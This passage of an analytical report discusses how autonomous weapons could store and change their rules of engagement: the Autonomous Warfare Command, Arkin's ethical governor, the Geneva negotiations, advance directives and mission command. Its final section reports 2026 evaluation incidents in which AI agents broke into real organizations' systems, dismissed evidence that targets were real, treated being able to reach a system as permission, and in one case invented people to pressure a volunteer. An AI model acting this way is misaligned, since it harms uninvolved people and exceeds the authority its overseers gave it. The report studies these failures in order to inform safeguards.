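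Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners want to send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7 and have the command partly working by October 1, 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, although the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

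The tasks Vincent lists concern robotics careers, talks with Congress about purchasing authority, and the choice of a commander. None of them changes Directive 3000.09 or anyone's rules of engagement, so for now the command does not affect what a weapon must do when its orders change. It may matter later, because its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, which would increase the number of weapons that each new order has to reach. A single headquarters could also impose one format for those orders on all the services.

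### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux thinks the Pentagon has spent too much effort on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. The monograph proposes clearer requirements for the people who decide to use one, under four headings:

- *Certification.* One organization, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would own the doctrine and training. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
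- *Authority.* Policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might control those that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. Planning by a trained staff would count as appropriate human judgment.
- *Restrictions.* The Pentagon could forbid certain targets, but most limits would come from a checklist for each mission. It would cover flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
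- *Accountability.* Units would report and investigate mistakes, and a shared database like the one for aviation safety would spread the lessons.

The checklist is the part most useful for handling rule changes. A limit on how long the weapon can go without human contact is much like a permission that expires. Deveraux also suggests refining the list of targets for each phase of an operation, as artillery staffs already do. This resembles the Army lawyers' advice to print the rules for every phase on one card. The weapon could carry several approved sets of targets, and a short message could switch it from one to the next.

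The proposal does little to address changes that planners did not expect. A staff can be fully certified, complete the checklist and release a weapon lawfully, then have no way to update it when the mission becomes humanitarian. Moving release authority down to battalions makes this harder. Officers there know the ground best, but they are usually the last to hear that a government has changed its policy. But Deveraux reasonably worries that a weapon only a four-star general may release will seldom be available when troops need it. One answer would be to let battalions launch the weapon while every headquarters above them keeps the power to recall it.

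Deveraux also writes that a unit in danger of losing its position needs less certainty about targets than one firing into a planned area where there may be civilians. Soldiers make that adjustment. In a machine, it would mean lowering the confidence threshold during a fight, which loosens the rules. The people who want the lower threshold would be under attack and in no state to consider who else might be nearby, so commanders should decide before the mission how far the threshold may fall and who may lower it.

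### Tyres on tanks

The enemy can also force a change. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an opponent who put tyres on tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognized them. Engineers could retrain the software in hours. Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough ask whether the retraining would first require a new legal review in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy.

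Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Its lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a banned category. Under Army rules, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid, and a single office in the Army's legal branch has to issue a new one.

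Whether the tyre update crosses that line is debatable. The weapon's intended use has not changed, since it still attacks tanks. But software trained to recognise a tank under a pile of tyres may also mistake a farm vehicle under a tarpaulin for a tank. Suppose, for illustration, that the old version would fire at one in 10,000 harmless vehicles and the new one at one in 1,000. If the weapon inspects 2,000 harmless vehicles on a mission, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 0.2 to 2. That would be a substantial change in the weapon's effects, but testers would find it only if they tried the update on harmless vehicles as well as tanks.

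The ICRC would require a new review whenever a change affects how the system selects or engages targets, as the tyre update does. This test is safer, but it could mean a review for nearly every retraining. McKee and Colclough fear that one central office could not keep up in a war like the one in Ukraine, where each side responds quickly to the other's innovations. They suggest that lawyers in the unit do a first review, that theatre headquarters approve changes to systems whose basic design has already passed review, and that a fast-track board handle urgent cases.

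The second suggestion suits changes in the rules of engagement especially well. Reviewers could approve a range of settings in advance, such as a maximum area, a maximum duration and a list of target types. An officer who shrinks the area or removes a target type stays within that range and doesn't need a lawyer's review. Adding trucks to the target list of a weapon approved only for tanks goes outside it. Retraining is harder to cover this way because it changes how the weapon recognizes a tank while every visible setting stays the same. The engineers should therefore have to show the lawyer test results, including how often the new version mistakes civilian vehicles for targets.

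A fast review also matters less in some cases than in others. If engineers find that a weapon mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, commanders can stop using it against troop carriers immediately and wait for the review before they resume. If an update helps the weapon find more tanks, delaying it lets some tanks escape. That can be dangerous when the tanks are advancing on one's own troops, which is the strongest argument for having a qualified lawyer near the front.

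### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which takes decisions by consensus. On September 4, 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on elements for a possible agreement. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), all 128 states parties agreed to them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the text weaker than the discussions but good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

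The review conference that followed in November gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument instead of starting treaty negotiations. It put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate for a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. The Swiss ambassador who presided defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, called it a diluted mandate.

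The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft of the elements that the September report has since replaced, addressed changes after launch fairly directly. It said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, and give people understandable interfaces. It did not require anyone to watch a weapon in real time. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody could recall if it had a timer, but the timer, as with mines, may still be running when a ceasefire begins.

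Another provision in that draft would have barred a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This sensibly rules out a system that authorizes itself to attack new targets. Read literally, it might also rule out one that suspends its own attacks when the situation looks wrong. Designers could avoid this problem by having a commander approve, before launch, the conditions for pausing, which would make pausing part of the mission's parameters. A future text would be better if it expressly allowed a system to restrict itself.

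By July 2026 the draft still required human judgement and control, with four specific measures, and prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. But the ICRC found that it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. In the ICRC's view, this change and the lack of any ban on targeting people significantly weakened the text. The ICRC still urged states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiation.

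The September report also changed the definition, from a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components in the December draft to a combination "operating together". The chair of the talks said the new words mean the same as the old ones. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and whichever launcher is free fires. Such a network can change from hour to hour. If Sari is right, a software update to a distant radar could alter how a weapon chooses its targets, and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon might never hear of it.

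### Weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, mainly because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. Wounded people may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help. States disagree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. Someone stealing weapons from a base may be a fighter or an ordinary thief, depending on whom the theft is meant to help.

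The ICRC also fears that these weapons would spread to policing, where force must be a last resort. This is a serious concern for the missions in this report, because a force that brings such weapons for combat will still have them when it guards a food queue.

Deveraux sees no technological reason why a machine could not identify fighters by the usual signs, such as a weapon in hand, an enemy uniform, or a position inside enemy-held territory. Deveraux also predicts that machines will probably learn to handle surrender, and points out that people misidentify targets too. Even Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who doubts that robots can judge who is a legitimate target, accepts that they could recognize surrender quite accurately in several kinds of warfare. Deveraux still acknowledges that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, and expects the first of these weapons to operate far from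 civilians.

Deveraux's signs would work best on a front line between two uniformed armies, but they fail where roles shift quickly. Around Belet Huen, many Somalis carried weapons for reasons that had nothing to do with the Canadians. Insurgents often wear no uniform, and enemy control of an area changes as a mission moves from combat to stabilization. A better camera would not fix this, because the missing information is about the mission and the person's purpose. For missions that mix combat, policing and aid, the case for excluding people as targets is therefore much stronger than the case against.

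The exclusion could endanger troops whose outpost is about to be overrun. They might want a gun that fires at anyone who crosses the perimeter, and they may die if a human has to approve each shot. They could still use a remotely controlled gun, which falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person chooses the target, but it would be slower and an enemy could jam its control signal.

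A ban would also leave much of the original problem unsolved. Weapons that attack vehicles kill the people inside, and a personnel carrier whose crew has stopped to surrender may have the same radar signature as one whose crew is still fighting.

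## Putting rules of engagement into software: the ethical governor and advance directives

Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva drafts leave engineers to work out how a weapon could store its rules and replace them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the first detailed design in a 2007 report. The main part of his design is the *ethical governor*, a program that sits between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. It is named after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast.

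### How the governor decides

When the control software proposes an action involving lethal force, the governor checks it. The governor can allow the action, change the weapon or the aiming point, or block the action and tell the operator which rule prevented it.

Each rule is a separate record with a description in English, a logical formula, a switch that makes the rule active or inactive, and a label that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. One prohibition, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Permanent prohibitions like those the sergeants in Somalia upheld would belong there. Mission rules are stored in short-term memory, which staff can rewrite for each operation.

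The robot may fire only if every part of this expression is true:

$$R \land (\lambda \geq \tau) \land \neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n) \land P$$

*R* means that a human has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. λ is the robot's certainty about the target's identity, as estimated by its perception system, and it must reach a threshold τ that someone sets before the mission. Each *F* is a prohibition, and any one that applies blocks the attack. Each *O* is an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and at least one must apply. *P* means that the governor has found a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within limits.

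Requiring an obligation before the robot can attack makes changing the rules safer. Obligations come only from the mission rules, so a robot whose mission rules have been erased cannot attack anyone. An engineer replacing the mission rules should therefore delete the old obligations first, load the new prohibitions next and add the new obligations last. In the reverse order, the robot could briefly have an obligation to attack with no mission prohibitions to limit it.

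The same requirement removes some human discretion. Rules of engagement mostly permit force without requiring it, and people sometimes decline to use it. In 2003 a Patriot battery had authority to shoot at fifteen missiles on its screen, but its commanders distrusted the screen and held fire. A governor obligated to engage missiles would have fired unless somebody stopped it.

Arkin gave that job to the operator, with the help of a program called the responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that advises the operator before a mission. The advisor also includes an override for stopping the robot, which Arkin, in *Communications of the ACM*, compares to a big red button. If the mission rules change in flight, the operator has accepted responsibility only for the mission under the old rules, so loading new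 rules should require a new acceptance.

### How far Arkin tested it

Arkin's group ran the governor in a simulator, with a drone searching for enemy troops inside two marked zones. The control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so there were attacks for the governor to block. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and stopped the attack.

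In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor searched for and found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The weapon data were invented, and the demonstrations assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. The rules did not change during either flight.

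These runs show that the logic works when its inputs are correct. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier quotes the 2007 report's description of its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin later told Robohub that the group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

### One truck under two sets of rules

Suppose a drone using Arkin's design sees a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back and three men aboard. Its perception system identifies the vehicle as a militia gun truck with a certainty of 0.95, above the 0.90 threshold. Under the combat rules, the militia is a declared hostile force. Headquarters then replaces those rules with peacekeeping rules, while the truck stays where it is.

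| Step | Combat rules | Peacekeeping rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Accepted for the combat mission | Needs a new acceptance |
| Identification | Passes | Passes, but belonging to the militia no longer justifies an attack |
| Law-of-war prohibitions | None applies | None applies |
| Mission prohibitions | Truck is inside the permitted zone, so no veto | No warning given and lesser measures untried, so veto |
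| Obligation | Met, because the force is hostile | Not met, because the crew has not attacked or threatened anyone |
| Limit on harm | Counts bystanders | Counts bystanders and the crew |
| Result | Drone fires | Drone holds fire and reports |

The permanent rules and the camera image are the same in both columns. The governor re-evaluates the active rules for every action the control software proposes, so the drone can apply the new rules the next time the governor runs.

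Now suppose one of the men swings the gun towards a line of people waiting for food. This makes no difference under the combat rules, but under the peacekeeping rules the drone may fire only if he is about to shoot. The drone's software does not detect whether he is.

### Terms that no sensor reports

Changing the rules is easy only if the perception system already supplies every fact the new rules depend on. A drone built for combat may recognize trucks, tanks and zone boundaries, but the peacekeeping rules also depend on whether anyone has given a warning, whether a lesser measure would work, and whether the man shows hostile intent. The warning is easy to log, but the other two need judgement.

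Simple logic programs commonly treat a statement as false unless something has reported it as true. If a drone can't detect hostile intent, the obligation to stop an attacker never applies, and the drone holds fire. But if it can't detect surrender, the prohibition on shooting people who surrender never applies either, and the drone may shoot them. Before accepting a new set of rules, the software should therefore check that a sensor or a person can report whether each term in the rules applies. It should also be able to record a fact as unknown, and hold fire when it doesn't know whether a prohibition applies.

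An engineer could replace hostile intent with a measurable test, such as a gun barrel pointed within ten degrees of a person for two seconds. Lieutenant-Colonel Mathieu did much the same in Somalia when he defined hostile intent by weapons held parallel to the ground. Like his definition, a measurable test changes who may be shot, so it needs the same approval as a new rule.

A better detector would help, but the reliability of its alarms would still depend on the mission. Suppose software flags 95 per cent of armed men who are about to attack and 5 per cent of those who are not. In a battle where half of 10,000 armed men are about to attack, it flags 4,750 attackers and 250 others, so 95 per cent of its alarms are right. At a peacekeeping checkpoint where only ten of the 10,000 are about to attack, it flags nine or ten attackers and about 500 others, so about 2 per cent of its alarms are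 right. A threshold that suited the battle would be disastrous at the checkpoint. The threshold should therefore be recalculated whenever the mission rules change.

"Proportionate" is difficult for a different reason. In Arkin's prototype, someone rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and a table sets how much incidental harm each rating allows. A target rated 2 justifies low harm, while only a target rated 5 justifies high harm. The program can count the people within a blast radius, but the moral judgement is in the table's values, which Arkin's group made up for the demonstration. The table would also be wrong under law-enforcement rules, because it leaves out the life of the person being attacked.

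J. F. R. Boddens Hosang, deputy director of legal affairs at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, notes in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the text of ROE does not normally mention necessity and proportionality, because everyone understands that they apply to all uses of force. Software includes only what someone has written into it, so engineers who translate only the text of an order might leave proportionality out.

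### Rules written for particular weapons

Boddens Hosang, writing in a personal capacity, suggests another way to narrow the gap between orders and sensors. Traditional ROE are written for the person who operates a weapon, and they regulate its use and effects without explaining how to work it. For instance, an order may forbid artillery fire unless an observer can see the target. Boddens Hosang thinks traditional ROE can cope with autonomous weapons, but that armed forces may eventually have to move from "operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE".

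NATO and the European Union already publish model rules with blanks, marked "[DESIG]", that planners fill in for each operation. A rule for one type of drone could have blanks for the target, the area and the end time, and could mention only what that drone can measure. The drone would not have to interpret anyone's intent to follow a rule such as "Attack air-defence radars in area [DESIG] until [DESIG]".

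Crews of Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, have worked in a similar way. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) describe a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors who review the coming mission before each deployment. The board prepares "packages" of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour, and the captain activates one when the situation calls for it. To change the rules, the captain chooses a package that the board has already discussed. The captain still has to recognize which situation the ship is in, and Feldman, Dant and Massey warn that designers cannot foresee every context.

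Weapon-specific rules also give staff more to write and update. A force with 12 types of autonomous weapon and five possible missions would need 60 sets of rules. If a government added one restriction, staff would have to translate it for all 12 types, and any type they forgot would keep operating under the old rules. A general order in ordinary language should therefore remain the master version, with a record of which weapon settings come from each sentence.

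### Language models at a checkpoint

Staff could avoid much of this translation if machines could read the general order directly. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models as controllers of a simulated military checkpoint with drones, ground vehicles and robots. The models ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, as they might have to in the field.

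When a command arrives, a search program picks the three most relevant rules from a file. The language model receives the command, those rules and the positions of the machines, and replies with a list of actions. The same model, with different instructions, then checks that list against the rules. The researchers call this checker JudgeLLM.

Each model received the same ten commands. Some were routine, such as moving a drone to the east gate. Others were reports of unknown vehicles at two gates at once. One command, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", conflicted with a rule that every gate must keep at least one machine.

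The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten commands and averaged 4.17 seconds from command to completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 80 per cent by JudgeLLM's assessment and 70 per cent by a stricter test that required every action and rule to be exactly right. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest success rate, was the slowest at 6.79 seconds, and failed every test involving a conflict with the rules.

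LLaMA's two scores differ by only one of the ten commands. Even if the commands had been a random sample of real ones, a model that passed all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. JudgeLLM's verdicts also determined the looser score, so each model was in effect grading its own output. The commands were about guarding gates and inspecting vehicles. None required a model to decide whether to shoot somebody, and the rules in the file stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore tested whether small models follow fixed rules, which is necessary for handling a change in the rules but much easier.

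When rules change, the search step could miss a new one. The program ranks rules partly by *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both. The command to send everything to the east gate shares only "all", "to" and "gate" with the rule "keep at least one asset assigned to each gate at all times", which is 3 words out of 16, or about 0.19. If headquarters added the rule "Let ambulances through without inspection", it would share no words with the report "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" and would score zero. The new rule could be in the file, correctly worded and properly authorized, and still never reach the model. Sending the whole list of rules every time would be safer while the list is short.

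Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might corrupt the rule file or hide instructions in a message to the model. A plain-language rule file therefore needs the same signatures and serial numbers as an order to cease fire.

### Which version of a rule applies

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system in which rules run as legal clauses, designed for AI agents in business and government as well as in defence. A register ties each agent to a legally responsible person. A program checks the clauses before the agent acts and records each verdict. If the clauses do not settle a matter, the program sends it to a named human.

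For the armed forces, the clauses would include ROE, targeting directives and the commander's intent. Some attacks would need approval from more than one officer.

Under the proposal, the applicable law is the law "as in force at the time of the act", so a weapon would have to comply with the rules in effect at the moment of the strike, even if they had changed since launch. Directive 3000.09 leaves this question open. Some clauses are deterministic (the same facts always produce the same verdict), while others depend on an evaluation of meaning. A map boundary suits a deterministic clause, but "hostile intent" would depend on evaluation, which again raises the problem of what the sensors can report.

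A weapon that has lost contact can apply only the latest version it received, and cannot refer a difficult case to anyone. Blycha and colleagues provide for withdrawing an agent's authority, but this works only if the withdrawal reaches the agent or the authority expires by itself. They have yet to do practical testing and a formal analysis of possible attacks, so the proposal is best read as a specification. Its most useful idea for a weapon is the verdict that refers an unclear case to a human, because Arkin's logic alone decides only whether to fire.

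### Directives for a machine beyond contact

Somebody must make the difficult decisions beforehand when a submarine drone will be out of contact for weeks or a defence has to react in milliseconds. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows a model from medicine, the advance care directive, which records the treatments a patient would accept or refuse after losing the ability to decide. Such directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted to avoid measures such as tube feeding near the end of life.

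In Devitt's proposal, a commander signs an *advance control directive* before the machine leaves. To prepare it, the commander works through possible events in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long patrol, so that a person can think about each decision. The directive sets out the machine's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the authorized response.

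Devitt stresses that a signature on an advance directive is not enough. Courts give more weight to a medical directive if the patient was well informed and had discussed it at length with doctors. By the same reasoning, a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not really made the decision. In Beirut, nobody gave Geraghty the FBI's findings about the embassy bomb, so a directive he signed that summer would have prepared the guards for the wrong attack.

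Devitt reports that medical advance directives have had some benefit for dementia patients, and for elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, but also "a wealth of evidence" that they often make no difference to important outcomes. Illness seldom follows the course that patient and doctor discussed, and the right choice changes with the patient's condition. Devitt thinks military planners should take this seriously, but adds that a machine's functions can be limited and that it will not change its mind about the agreement.

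That second difference also has a drawback. When a medical directive does not fit the situation, a relative or doctor can work out what the patient would have wanted. A drone on the seabed has no one to do this. Planners cannot compensate by writing more scenarios, because ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million.

A directive therefore needs an instruction for events that match none of its scenarios. Devitt's list of suggested contents has no separate entry for such an instruction, but it would fit under safety procedures, which the list includes. For a weapon, the instruction could be to hold fire while trying to reach a commander, as the captain of U-2326 did in 1945.

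The machine must still recognize when it is in an unforeseen situation. Devitt wants it to identify differences between its surroundings and the baseline data in the directive, which would help if the commander had recorded assumptions such as "no shelling in this district". But every mission differs somewhat from its plan, so a machine that stops for small differences will stop on nearly every patrol. If it responds only to large ones, it may treat a relief convoy as the nearest thing in its directive, which could be an enemy supply column. Devitt also notes that recognizing when an AI system has become untrustworthy may be an intractable problem. Sensor confidence does not solve this problem, because a system that classifies an object as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence may be looking at cardboard wheels.

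Advance directives are more convincing for missions where little can change, as in Devitt's example of robots searching a tunnel for trapped miners, than for missions that may turn from combat to aid while the machine is away.

### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) borrows Devitt's phrase but relies less on listing scenarios. It starts from *mission command*, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper objects to the more common demand for meaningful human control, which it takes to mean that a person can watch a machine and intervene. An enemy can jam the link this requires, and waiting for a person may lose the speed that the army bought the machine for. The paper also argues that armies already assign responsibility through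 command.

The paper explains the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and the threat from anti-aircraft missiles rules out a helicopter. The commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

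On the way, the vehicle slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It sends a second message saying it is proceeding at once, and takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to reassess which principles of mission command a machine can meet. They compare their answers with R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army.

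| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in the sense of functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They argue that a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. They think a machine can meet the other five principles, at least in a limited form. The story is weak support for that claim, because they decided that the vehicle would succeed. They also cite recent advances in AI, but they acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured what a machine understands, so their "yes" on shared understanding is premature. Their "yes" on mission orders is easier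 to accept when the order contains a destination and a time limit.

Encoding a mission's purpose in a machine could help it respond when circumstances change. A vehicle given the goal of saving a life, and not just a route, can reject the route if it becomes impassable instead of getting stuck. A weapon given the goal of protecting an aid convoy might recognize that an attack would scatter the people waiting for food, even if no rule mentioned them.

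But the commander's order in the story is ambiguous. It required the vehicle to report a delay above 5 per cent to the commander, but did not say that it had to wait for permission. Hepworth and colleagues nonetheless describe 5 per cent as an allowable limit and the detour as originally unapproved. Either reading is reasonable. A machine-readable order would have to specify whether the vehicle must report or halt when the delay exceeds 5 per cent, and whether the earlier delay for dust counts towards that figure.

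The larger difficulty is that the vehicle in the story gained freedom when its link failed, whereas an expiring permission reduces a machine's authority when contact is lost. Extra freedom is sensible when a patient may die from delay and the choice is between two tracks through a wood. But Hepworth and colleagues propose their approach for all military AI systems, including weapons. If a weapon could relax its limits whenever a message failed, an enemy could jam its link to make it more dangerous to everyone nearby, perhaps to provoke an attack on civilians or break a ceasefire.

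The order itself needs to label the two kinds of limit differently. A machine out of contact may change its route, speed or fuel use to serve the commander's purpose. It should have no power to widen the list of targets, extend the area, lower the required certainty or prolong its own permission to attack. Under those labels, the vehicle could still have taken the detour, but the fallen tree would not have given an armed vehicle any new authority to shoot.

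## AI agents that acted on a false account of their situation, 2026

An advance directive helps only if the machine detects when its surroundings differ from those its commander described. Some of the best evidence on whether AI agents do this comes from tests unrelated to weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computers. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

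### What the models had been told

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers run these exercises to find out how much harm a model could do, so they switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in released products. The prompts stated there was no internet access. They set no limits on where the model could look for the data and did not list the systems that belonged to the exercise. Each model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

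Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a real public software registry, expecting the fictional target company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

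In two cases the exercise had broken down. The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the command to quit from working. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

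Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four runs, and in one it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

### Evidence that the briefing was wrong

Early on, Mythos 5 nearly recognized that it was on the real internet. It wrote in its reasoning that the registry's use of defences against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing there would then be a real attack. One step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure, gives two of its reasons. The model did not recognize the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When the security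 firms' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors.

Anthropic tested whether the model could interpret this evidence correctly by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the rest.

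The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that possibility. That share had fallen to almost zero by the time it published the package, although the evidence had grown stronger.

Replays with edited evidence are more worrying for weapon designers. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead in 22 per cent of replays.

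The internal research model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It counted 31 per cent of its evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66 per cent. Much later it saw the name of a company it recognized, declared the system out of bounds and stopped attacking. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so its decision to stop may have been mostly luck.

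### Right about the target, wrong about permission

Opus 4.7 more often recognized that the company was real, answering yes 89 per cent of the time when asked during the attack. When asked whether it was authorized to enter the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. It reasoned that the organizers must have arranged this, because the company shared the target's name and could be reached from the exercise network.

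Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery with different clues. In the unedited version, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of that interaction was reading without changing anything. A message from the operator forbidding access cut the figure to zero. When researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

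This is the paper's most useful result for rules of engagement. Opus 4.7 identified the target correctly, but it took its ability to reach the system as permission. A better sensor would not have prevented that mistake. A drone that correctly identifies a militia truck the morning after a peace agreement could make the same mistake if its software treats every target inside its assigned area as one it may attack.

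### How Anthropic's verdict changed

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the testing arrangements were more at fault than the models' own tendencies. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its operational security and the models' behaviour. The September paper names two faults. *Biased reasoning* is reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness* is pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

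The later verdict is better supported, because a model that had simply been misled should have changed course when the evidence changed. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew the environment was real. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced signs of "real" in 19 per cent of the steps where the written reasoning called the environment simulated. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the finding as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise.

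A separate incident suggests that an accurate briefing would not have been enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5, which took them in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Some of the prompts were faulty and led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also took unsanctioned action in runs where they had everything they needed.

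Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results for other developers' models were similar but less striking.

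### An exercise order in the real world

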